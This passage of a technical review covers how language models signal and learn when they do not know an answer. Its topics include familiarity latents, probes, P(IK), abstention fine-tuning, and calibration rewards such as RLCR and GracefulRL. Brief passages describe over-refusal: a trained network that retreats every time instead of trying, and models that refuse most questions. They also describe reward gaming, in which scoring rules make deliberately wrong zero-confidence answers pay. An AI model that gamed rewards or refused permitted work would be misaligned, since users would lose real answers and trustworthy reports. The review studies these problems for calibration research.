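Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted two detectors to find wrong answers instead of unfamiliar inputs. Their better method measures how much the final hidden state would have to change before the model preferred a different token. If *w* and *b* are the weights and constant that produce a token's logit, the distance from the top token *c* to an alternative *a* is approximately

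$$\frac{\bigl|(w_c-w_a)^{\top}z + b_c-b_a\bigr|}{\lVert w_c-w_a\rVert} .$$

The method adjusts this distance for how far *z* is from an estimated centre, then averages it over likely alternatives and over the tokens in the answer. A small average distance suggests the answer is wrong. On one set of common-sense questions and two sets of mathematics problems, the method's AUROC was 0.69–0.76 for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.63–0.73 for perplexity. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the ranges were 0.72–0.78 for the method and 0.62–0.72 for perplexity.

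The original version of this detector used the average hidden state of the training data as its centre. Computing that average is impractical for a large model, so the researchers derived a substitute from the weights of the final layer. For the Llama model, this substitute is zero. The adapted score therefore measures how firmly the model chooses its tokens, without comparing the question with any training examples. The researchers acknowledge that the score's advantage can shrink on short factual answers, such as those in TriviaQA, which are the most relevant to missing facts.

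### Unfamiliar questions and missing facts

A question about an obscure person's birthday looks like thousands of questions in the training text, with only the name changed. Conversely, a model may easily answer a question written in a style it has rarely seen.

| | The model can recall the fact | The model cannot recall the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | "When is Einstein's birthday?" | "When is Kalai's birthday?" |
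| Unfamiliar wording | "Upon what morn did the infant Einstein first draw breath?" | "Upon what morn did the infant Kalai first draw breath?" |

The probability of a question depends on both how common its wording is and how common the name in it is. Suppose the plain wording has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the archaic wording 10⁻¹⁵, while Einstein's name has a probability of 10⁻³ and Kalai's 10⁻⁹. Multiplying them gives 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹³ for the plain questions about Einstein and Kalai, and 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻²⁴ for the archaic ones. If a detector rejects everything below 10⁻¹⁵, it rejects the archaic question about Einstein, which the model could answer, and accepts the plain one about Kalai, which it couldn't. Raising the cutoff to 10⁻¹⁰ rejects both questions about Kalai but still rejects the archaic one about Einstein. No cutoff accepts both questions about Einstein and rejects both about Kalai,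 because the archaic question about Einstein is less probable than the plain one about Kalai.

Distances between hidden states and the error in imitating a random network also mostly detect the bottom row. They are useful if a system fails on strange inputs, as the BBC summariser did, but poorly suited to finding missing facts. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) creates unfamiliar prompts by, for example, adding a distracting fifth option, "The correct answer is A", to a multiple-choice mathematics question. The extra option may confuse a model without removing any of its knowledge.

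Long-tail questions, such as those *RPDR* (2026) tries to answer using retrieved documents, belong in the top right cell. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) collects 1,094 such questions from little-seen web pages, where sources may give different accounts of the same fact. A model may have learned one account and missed another, and nothing in the wording of the question shows this.

Confidence in the answer can reveal missing facts in both rows, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. But it misses cases where the model repeats a popular wrong answer. Co-occurrence counts can also help in both rows if a program can identify the entities, because the counts don't depend on how the user phrases the question.

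A detector that looks at individual tokens, as AP-OOD does, might flag an unusual name in an ordinary question. But a rare name can belong to a famous person, and someone called John Smith may appear in only one obituary. To catch a question about a birthday the model never learned, a detector would have to respond to whether the model recognises the person, however common the name.

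## Internal signals that separate known from unknown entities

Several language models have familiarity signals in their hidden states that distinguish entities they know something about from entities they don't. A model could use these signals to decide when to abstain, provided they still work when someone asks for an obscure fact about a famous person.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label, such as whether the model will answer correctly, from a hidden state. If the probe works on new questions, the hidden state contains the relevant information, but the model may not use it.

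A sparse autoencoder learns without labels. It turns a hidden state *x* into a much longer list of numbers *a*, then rebuilds *x* from that list:

$$a = f(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x \approx aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The function *f* sets every number below a threshold to zero. The entries in the list are called latents, and only a few are active at once because training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises nonzero numbers. Many latents each respond to one recognisable thing. Each latent has its own direction, a row of *W*<sub>dec</sub>. Adding a multiple of that direction to the hidden state, which researchers call steering, has the same effect as making the latent more active.

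### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for familiarity signals in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. They had the models complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as one naming the director of *12 Angry Men*. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

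These labels depend on the model's answers, not on how often an entity appeared in training. A rarely mentioned film would count as known if the model recalled two facts about it. The researchers acknowledge that a lucky guess or a failure of recall could put an entity in the wrong group.

Each latent's score is how much more often it was active on one group of names, known or unknown, than on the other. A latent that is active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8. Ranking the latents by their lowest score across the four entity types picks out those that work for every type. The highest-ranked latents were in the middle layers.

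In the smaller model, the top latent for known entities is active on LeBron James and San Francisco. The top latent for unknown entities is active on the made-up player Wilson Brown and on the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Most words in the altered names are common, so this latent doesn't respond only to rare words. On 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, the latents for unknown entities were active more often and the latents for known entities less often.

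To test whether the latents affect behaviour, the researchers steered the chat version of the smaller model, which normally declined some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strong steering with the unknown-entity latent made it decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent slightly reduced refusals and made the model invent details about Wilson Brown. Changing the weights so that no part of the network could write along the unknown-entity direction made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

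The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their latents also affected the chat model. This suggests that pretraining produces the familiarity signal and later training connects it to declining to answer.

The latents also influence recall. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some parts of the network copy an entity's attributes to the place where the answer begins. These parts attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced that attention even for known entities.

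The signal had much less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering shifted this only slightly.

### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers split the model's computation into features, which resemble latents, and traced how the features strengthen or suppress one another on a single prompt.

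If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can't find a record of him. Without the chat format, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". The tracing suggests that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when the model replies to a user, and that features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. For Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

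The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

The same mechanism can produce wrong answers. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the features for declining. The model then had to name a paper, and a famous one in his field was a plausible guess. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined. Without any intervention,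 it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

A model can also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the same model was told that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It declined to answer, although it normally gives the right answer, 3√3. Features for playing a child had strengthened the "I don't know" features.

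### Signals at their natural strength

Steering shows how a model responds to a strong intervention, which may differ from what happens on an ordinary question. Ferrando and colleagues added directions about twice as large as the hidden state. Anthropic's researchers also needed strong interventions, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question.

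In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested the Gemma latents at the values they take on ordinary questions. They first confirmed that the latents distinguish known from unknown entities, with an AUROC of 0.87 for the known-entity latent and 0.75 for the unknown-entity latent. Strong steering raised abstention on questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%.

Setting the unknown-entity latent to a value near the top of its natural range, only at the entity's name, raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the noise. A value far above the natural range raised it by 12 points. A different direction, for refusing instructions, changed refusals by 29 points at a natural value, so effects of this kind are possible without extreme values.

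Che and Li also paired questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. Gemma abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. If a signal causes this gap, copying its value from an unknown question into a known one should make the model abstain more, and the reverse should make it abstain less. They also tested a simpler signal, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities, in both Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's abstention gap was 44.8 points.

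| Signal | Share of the gap that copying into known questions reproduces | Share of the gap that copying into unknown questions removes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity latent | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, known-entity latent | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, difference of averages | 27% | 61% |
| Llama, difference of averages | 89% | 7% |

Neither latent had any effect clearly different from zero. In Llama, adding the difference of averages produces almost the full gap, but removing it changes little, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma, removing it has a larger effect than adding it. Both models therefore contain information about familiarity, but the single latents seem to explain little of their ordinary abstention.

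The known-entity latent also explains little of the models' recall. Gemma answered questions about a game more accurately when the questions used its common name, *Battlefield Play4Free*, instead of the rarer abbreviation BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs of names, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and made the latent more active. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name into the question with the rare name recovered almost all of the gain, but copying only the latent's value recovered none.

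### Errors that look like recall

The paper wrongly attributed to Karpathy is still connected to him through his field. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* examines whether internal signals can detect such errors. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on the city's strong association with him, but if it says the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it may have no information about her and just be naming a city.

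The researchers tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 statements built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They called the error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and an unassociated one otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

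The table shows how well different signals distinguished each kind of error from right answers, measured by AUROC. The first three rows are probes, and the last two use a single number.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
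| Hidden state just before the answer | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every signal detects unassociated errors well but associated errors poorly. In an associated error, information about the subject flows to the answer about as strongly as when the model answers correctly. The researchers conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject, not whether the answer is true.

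The sorting method explains part of this contrast, because the researchers defined the two kinds of error by attention to the name. They did not sort the right answers this way, although some of those must have depended on the name less than average. But page views show the same pattern, and the researchers did not use them to sort the errors.

The mix of errors changes with popularity. For roughly the third of subjects with the fewest page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most viewed group, the figures were 34% and 14%. A familiarity signal could therefore detect most errors about obscure people but would miss many errors about famous ones. Training has a similar limit, since Llama learned to decline 82% of new questions that produced unassociated errors but only 33% of those that produced associated ones.

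### Signals that models leave unused

Someone who knows only that Allan Peiper is an Australian cyclist can say he was probably born in Australia, without guessing a town. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested whether language models fall back on general answers in this way. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should be informative but assert only what they know.

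The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They took facts from Wikipedia and replaced the real names with invented ones of a similar background. In a sample checked against the training text, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, while the median invented name appeared at most twice.

In models with more than 2 billion weights, a probe at the end of the name distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9. Another probe, just before the answer, could predict whether the model would give a specific or a general answer. Yet the models mostly gave specific answers for both real and invented names. When the researchers compared the probabilities of ready-made answers, the larger models still assigned a higher probability to a specific place than to a safe phrase such as "his birthplace".

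That preference may reflect ordinary writing more than a failure to use the signal. Few texts say that someone was born in "his birthplace", and Pythia is a base model that wasn't trained to abstain. The probe's success at separating very rare names from frequent ones also doesn't show how finely it could measure frequency. The popularity rankings that Mozafari and colleagues collected have the same limitation.

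*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studied questions with false premises, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", and corrected versions of them. In the best layer of Qwen2.5 7B, a probe trained on English questions told the two apart with 89% accuracy in English and 79% in Khmer. A simple linear map between the hidden states of different languages closed most of these gaps, so the signal seems to be largely the same across languages.

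Telling a model that a question might have a false premise also helped it respond correctly, raising Qwen2.5 72B's success on English questions from 58.5% to 72.1%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the models were not making full use of the information in their hidden states. However, the hint reveals part of the answer, and the test included only questions with false premises, so it doesn't measure how often a hinted model would reject a sound question. Spotting a false premise also requires knowledge, such as the fact that OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas a question about an obscure person's birthday contains nothing false.

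*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) connected internal signals to training counts more directly, using OLMo 2 and its public training text. For facts about rare entities, defined as those whose names appeared exactly once in that text, a linear probe on the hidden states scored 84%, while the models' own answers scored 54%. The gap was smaller in larger models. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models store many rare facts they cannot recall directly.

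Ye and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether their own answers were right. They report that the judgements were reliable for material in the training text (83% correct) and close to chance for later events (49%). But a model that gets most answers right can score well just by calling every answer right. The model with 32 billion weights judged 83.8% of its answers to academic questions correctly, and would have scored 83.0% by calling them all right. On one set of questions about later news, it scored 54.8%, below the 56.4% it would have scored by calling every answer wrong. The smallest model, with 7 billion weights, judged only 28% of its academic answers correctly because it called most of them wrong.

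### Recalling exactly as much as a model has seen

A model might have some access to how much it has learned about a person, even if it can't tell which answers are right. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested this with the diaries of invented people. Each person had one to eight diary entries, and each entry was a separate training document. The researchers asked the models to recall all of a person's entries in order, and counted an answer as correct only if it contained every entry, without mistakes or extra entries. They trained the models on this task with 90% of the people and tested them on some of the others.

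Small models produced a seemingly random number of entries, leaving some out or inventing extra ones. Larger models learned to produce the right number, though the size they needed depended on their design. With 8,000 people in the training data, the OPT and Pythia models improved with size, but Flan-T5 models of every size still produced a random number. With 32,000 people, the larger Flan-T5 models improved too. The models did no worse on people with eight entries than on people with one.

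The models did much better when all of a person's entries were in a single document. Flan-T5 was almost perfect in that case, so its difficulty was combining information from separate documents.

A model could stop at the right number without having stored a total. The entries were numbered, so it could recall entry 1, then entry 2, and stop when it had no memory of another. The test also concerns how many different documents a model has seen about someone, not how often it has seen the same fact. If eight websites copied one obituary, the model would see the same fact eight times but have only one obituary to recall.

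### The entity, the fact or the chance of being right

A familiarity signal could reflect how well the model knows the entity, whether it has stored the particular fact, or how likely its answer is to be right. For signals at the end of a name, word order often rules out the last two. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the name comes before "directed". These models compute each hidden state only from the current token and earlier ones, so a latent at the end of the name can't depend on which fact is needed to complete the sentence. At best, it can reflect how much the model knows about the film in general.

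Signals later in the prompt can be more specific. Ferrando and colleagues found a latent whose activation just before the answer distinguished an earlier Gemma chat model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, excluding questions the model declined. The same latent is active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

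In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer trivia questions correctly. The probes used each model's hidden states at the end of the question, before it began to answer. They also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. Their scores correlated strongly with whether models replied "I don't know". The scores seem to track the chance of being right, but they could partly reflect familiarity with the entity, since models answer more questions about famous people correctly.

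An experiment on a model with public training data could separate these explanations. The table shows how each kind of signal, measured at the end of the question, should behave on four types of question.

| Question | Signal for the entity | Signal for the stored fact | Signal for the chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous person, fact the model recalls | High | High | High |
| Famous person, fact the training text never states | High | Low | Low |
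| Famous person, stored fact the model fails to recall | High | High | Low |
| Obscure person, answer easy to guess from the name | Low | Low | High |

OLMo 2 would suit this experiment because Chan and colleagues counted how often entities appeared in its training data, alone and together, up to each saved version of the model. Gottesman and colleagues offer a smaller alternative, with 12 models trained on Wikipedia and a record of which training steps mention each entity. Researchers could ask several questions about each person, so that the entity's count stays fixed while the count for each fact varies. Sampling many answers to each question would estimate the model's chance of answering correctly, and Calderon and colleagues' test with the original passage would show whether the model had stored the fact.

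Famous people differ from obscure ones in more than how often they appear in training, so a stronger version would add invented people to the training text. One randomly chosen group would get biographies that omit the birthplace, and another would get biographies of the same length that include it. Varying the number of biographies from one to several hundred would show how the signal grows with frequency. If the signal on birthplace questions rises equally in both groups, it reflects the entity. If it rises only in the second group, it reflects either the stored fact or the chance of being right.

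Reversed questions, like the one about Oasis's first gig, could show whether a signal tracks the stored fact or the chance of being right. A signal for the stored fact should stay high in both directions, while a signal for the chance of being right should fall in the harder one. To test whether the signal affects when the model abstains, researchers could give the model the same chat training for both groups and then, as Che and Li did, copy the signal's natural values between questions.

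## Training a model to say that it does not know

A developer can train a model to abstain without working out what each of its internal signals means, because training can use any information in the hidden states that helps. Usually, the developer asks the model many questions with known answers and marks which ones it gets right, then trains it to predict whether it will answer correctly or to say "I don't know" to the questions it got wrong.

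### Predicting success before answering

In an early paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion weights to estimate their own probability of answering a question correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know".

The researchers added an extra output to the model that predicts, at the end of a question and before any answer, the probability that the model knows the answer. To make the training labels, they sampled 30 of the model's answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", so the best prediction for that question was 2/3. They trained the whole model on these labels.

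The table shows, as AUROC, how well the largest model's predictions separated questions it could usually answer from the rest. One version was trained only on trivia and the other on the first four tasks in the table, so neither was trained on the school mathematics problems.

| Test task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
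| Completing a story passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The version trained on trivia was also poorly calibrated on the other tasks, where it was mostly underconfident. It gave low probabilities to nearly all the story passages, so it would have withheld many right answers if it had answered only above 50%. Training on four tasks fixed this for the story passages but made the model overconfident on the school mathematics problems.

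### What the labels measure

Labels of this kind come from the model's own answers, so they reflect not only how often a fact appeared in training but also the model's size, the direction of the question, whether a more common fact overshadows the right one, and how easy the answer is to guess. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks a number in that range at random.

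The trained model's estimate of whether it would answer correctly also depended on information in the prompt. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance of answering correctly. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, the estimate rose to 78%, even though the fact's frequency in the training data was the same.

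P(IK) might also just measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, the researchers compared two models with 12 billion weights and different pretraining data. On trivia that only the first model got right, its average prediction was 0.46 and the second model's was 0.41. On trivia that only the second model got right, the first model's average was 0.41 and the second's was 0.48. The predictions therefore contain only a little information about the particular model.

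Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found even less evidence of self-knowledge. They trained models to predict whether a given answer was right, using about 20,000 graded answers, though 1,000 worked almost as well. A predictor built from Mistral 7B detected Llama 2 7B's errors better than one built from Llama 2 7B itself. Mistral 7B may have been able to answer more of the questions correctly, which would help because the predictor is given both the question and the answer.

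But the question alone also helped the predictor. When the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones and kept the original labels, the predictor got worse but still did about as well as a probe on the unmodified model. Frequency may explain part of this, because different models should tend to miss the same rare facts.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with ideal answers. If an example gives the birthday of someone absent from the model's earlier training data, the model cannot work out the date. Some researchers suspected that such examples teach it to produce a plausible date whether or not it has learned the right one.

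Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training data, when it had learned few of the unknown facts. Up to that point, those facts did almost no harm. With more passes it learned them, and its accuracy on other questions fell. If *k* and *u* are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, as shares of the training set, its accuracy in per cent was roughly

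$$36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u .$$

Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question that were not in the training data, though by less. Accuracy fell most when the training set contained only unknown facts. After 50 passes through that set, the model correctly answered 55.8% of new questions about facts it had reliably known before, compared with 95.6% when the researchers stopped training at the best point.

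This doesn't prove that the model had learned to guess. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the drop in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and tested another explanation, that new facts interfere with similar ones already in the weights. They made up places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

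Training on a million new facts lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points when the unknown places had realistic names, but by at most four when they had codes. This suggests that the harm did not come from learning to answer questions about unknown places, since both kinds of name would then have been equally damaging. The researchers partly prevented the harm by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities during fine-tuning. In their reproduction of the earlier experiment, this cut the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

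Interference explains why a model forgets facts it knew, but not how it responds to questions about facts it never knew. To study those responses, Kang, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two multiple-choice training sets in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). In one set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, they were split evenly between B and C.

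Both models favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. On the least familiar ones, the first model spread its probability evenly over the four letters, while the second divided it between B and C. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that a model that can't predict the individual answers to unfamiliar training questions can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among them. It then gives those answers to other unfamiliar questions.

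The result was similar when the researchers trained a model to reply "I don't know". When they attached this reply to unfamiliar trivia questions, the model gave it more often as test questions became less familiar. When they attached the same number of these replies to randomly chosen training questions, the model gave the reply about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar test questions. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts the same of a calibrated model.

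The training data has to pair "I don't know" with questions that the model being trained cannot answer. Training a large model to give that answer to questions a smaller model fails would teach it to withhold facts it knows. The labels can also go out of date if later training adds facts or makes others harder to recall.

### Attaching "I don't know" to the right questions

Gekhman and colleagues tried this with a training set in which the model did not know half the facts. When they trained the model on the correct answers, it answered every test question and got 43.0% right, even when they stopped training at the best point. When they replaced the answers it did not know with "I don't know", it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right.

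Wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% of all test questions, while right answers fell from 43% to 36%. The model therefore avoided most of its errors but lost about one in six of its right answers. The accuracy of the answers it gave no longer fell as training continued.

*R-Tuning*, by Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), keeps the correct answer in every training example and adds "I am sure" at the end if the original model had answered correctly, or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. This still trains the model on facts it doesn't know. But the researchers made only one pass through the data, and in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments the harm from learning unknown facts appeared later in training.

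The R-Tuning experiments used three models with 3 to 13 billion weights and measured average precision, a score that is high when a model's most confident answers are right. On factual questions from subjects not in the training data, the largest model scored 77.3 with R-Tuning and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, but the middle one scored 74.6 with R-Tuning and 78.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. On three sets of unanswerable questions, models trained with R-Tuning refused 87–99% of the questions, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused at most 35%. A model that refused every question it was given would have scored 100% on those sets.

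Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that needs no answer key. They asked the model each question ten times and labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". This usually gave slightly better average precision than checking the answers, although it labels a question "sure" when the model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. They also mention sorting questions by counting facts in the pretraining data, as Kandpal's group did, but they left this for later work because of the computing it would require.

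### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can give more information by stating how confident it is than by choosing between an answer and "I don't know". Standard reinforcement learning doesn't encourage this, because it gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model loses nothing by guessing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between *q* and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong).

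If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p) .$$

The model controls *q*, which appears only in the first term on the right. That term is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the model minimises its penalty by stating its true chance of being right. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

Squaring the difference is essential. Without it, the average penalty would be *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, this equals 0.7 − 0.4*q*, which is lowest when the model's stated confidence is 100%.

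With the point for a right answer, the average reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

An honest model gets a reward of *p*², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were only the Brier penalty, the model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

Some proper scoring rules still give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, adds ln *q* to the reward after a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) after a wrong one. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, but it would earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove their result for bounded scores, so it does not cover the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no limit.

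The Brier score also rewards discrimination. In the earlier example of ten birthdays, the constant confidence of 0.6 and the two-level confidence were both perfectly calibrated, but the average penalty is 0.24 for the constant confidence and 0.20 for the two-level one. The reward is therefore higher for the confidence that distinguishes between questions.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B with this method, called RLCR, on questions from HotpotQA. Each prompt included several paragraphs, but the researchers had removed some or all of the relevant ones from two thirds of the prompts. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions, including trivia. "Classifier" in the table means a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

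| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinary model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a confidence helped much less, lowering its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

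On the other question sets, RLCR ranked answers about as well as on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was seven times as large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. Yona and colleagues' simulation suggests that RLCR's AUROC of 0.68 is too low for a good abstention rule.

### Rewarding abstention

Developers can also reward abstention directly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. Answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, so the model should answer only when

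$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} .$$

A penalty of 1 makes the threshold 50%, and a penalty of 9 makes it 90%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training a model with a single penalty fixes its threshold, so changing the threshold generally requires retraining.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows how to turn such rewards into a reward for stated confidence by averaging over many thresholds. For a threshold *t*, the matching penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with stated confidence *c* would answer at every threshold below *c* and abstain at the rest. If each threshold has weight 2(1 − *t*), a right answer earns

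$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 2c - c^2 = 1-(1-c)^2 ,$$

and a wrong answer earns

$$-\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2 .$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. Training with the Brier score is therefore the same as training for all thresholds at once, with more weight on the low ones. A user can choose a threshold after training, but it will work as intended only where the model is well calibrated.

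A reward for abstention can also make a model stop trying. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, showed this with a small network that had to find its way through a maze or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. When the safe square earned 0.3 or more, a standard training method soon made the network retreat every time. Such a network almost never reaches the goal, so training rarely reinforces trying.

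Their method, GracefulRL, maximises

$$(1-c)\log P(\text{success}) + c\,\log\bigl(1-P(\text{error})\bigr) ,$$

where a higher *c* makes the model more cautious. As the chance of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so there is always pressure to try. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models this way on mathematics problems, with an instruction in each prompt on how cautious to be. One model can therefore learn several levels of caution. It also made fewer errors and solved more problems than an RLCR model that abstained below a confidence threshold.

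On AIME, a set of competition problems, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. The original success rate was at most 20.9%, so the model lost at least 15% of its correct answers, and it attempted no more than about 27% of the problems. The setting is still useful if avoiding errors matters more than answering every problem, but it may not work as well for recalling facts. A model can detect that its solution to a mathematics problem is not making progress, but recalling a birthday involves no steps that could visibly go wrong.

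### Abstaining on new subjects

Results conflict on whether a model that learns to abstain in one subject will abstain appropriately in another. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that abstention learned from example answers transfers poorly between subjects, and that later fine-tuning can erode it. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites a finding from AbstentionBench, a large set of unanswerable questions, that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining.

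*Abstain-R1* (2026) is more encouraging. It used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion weights to refuse unanswerable questions and say what was wrong with them. The model refused more of these questions in all eight subject areas of one test, and its accuracy on answerable questions stayed about the same or improved slightly. It also refused more unanswerable questions in another test, which it had not trained on and which included long-tail facts.

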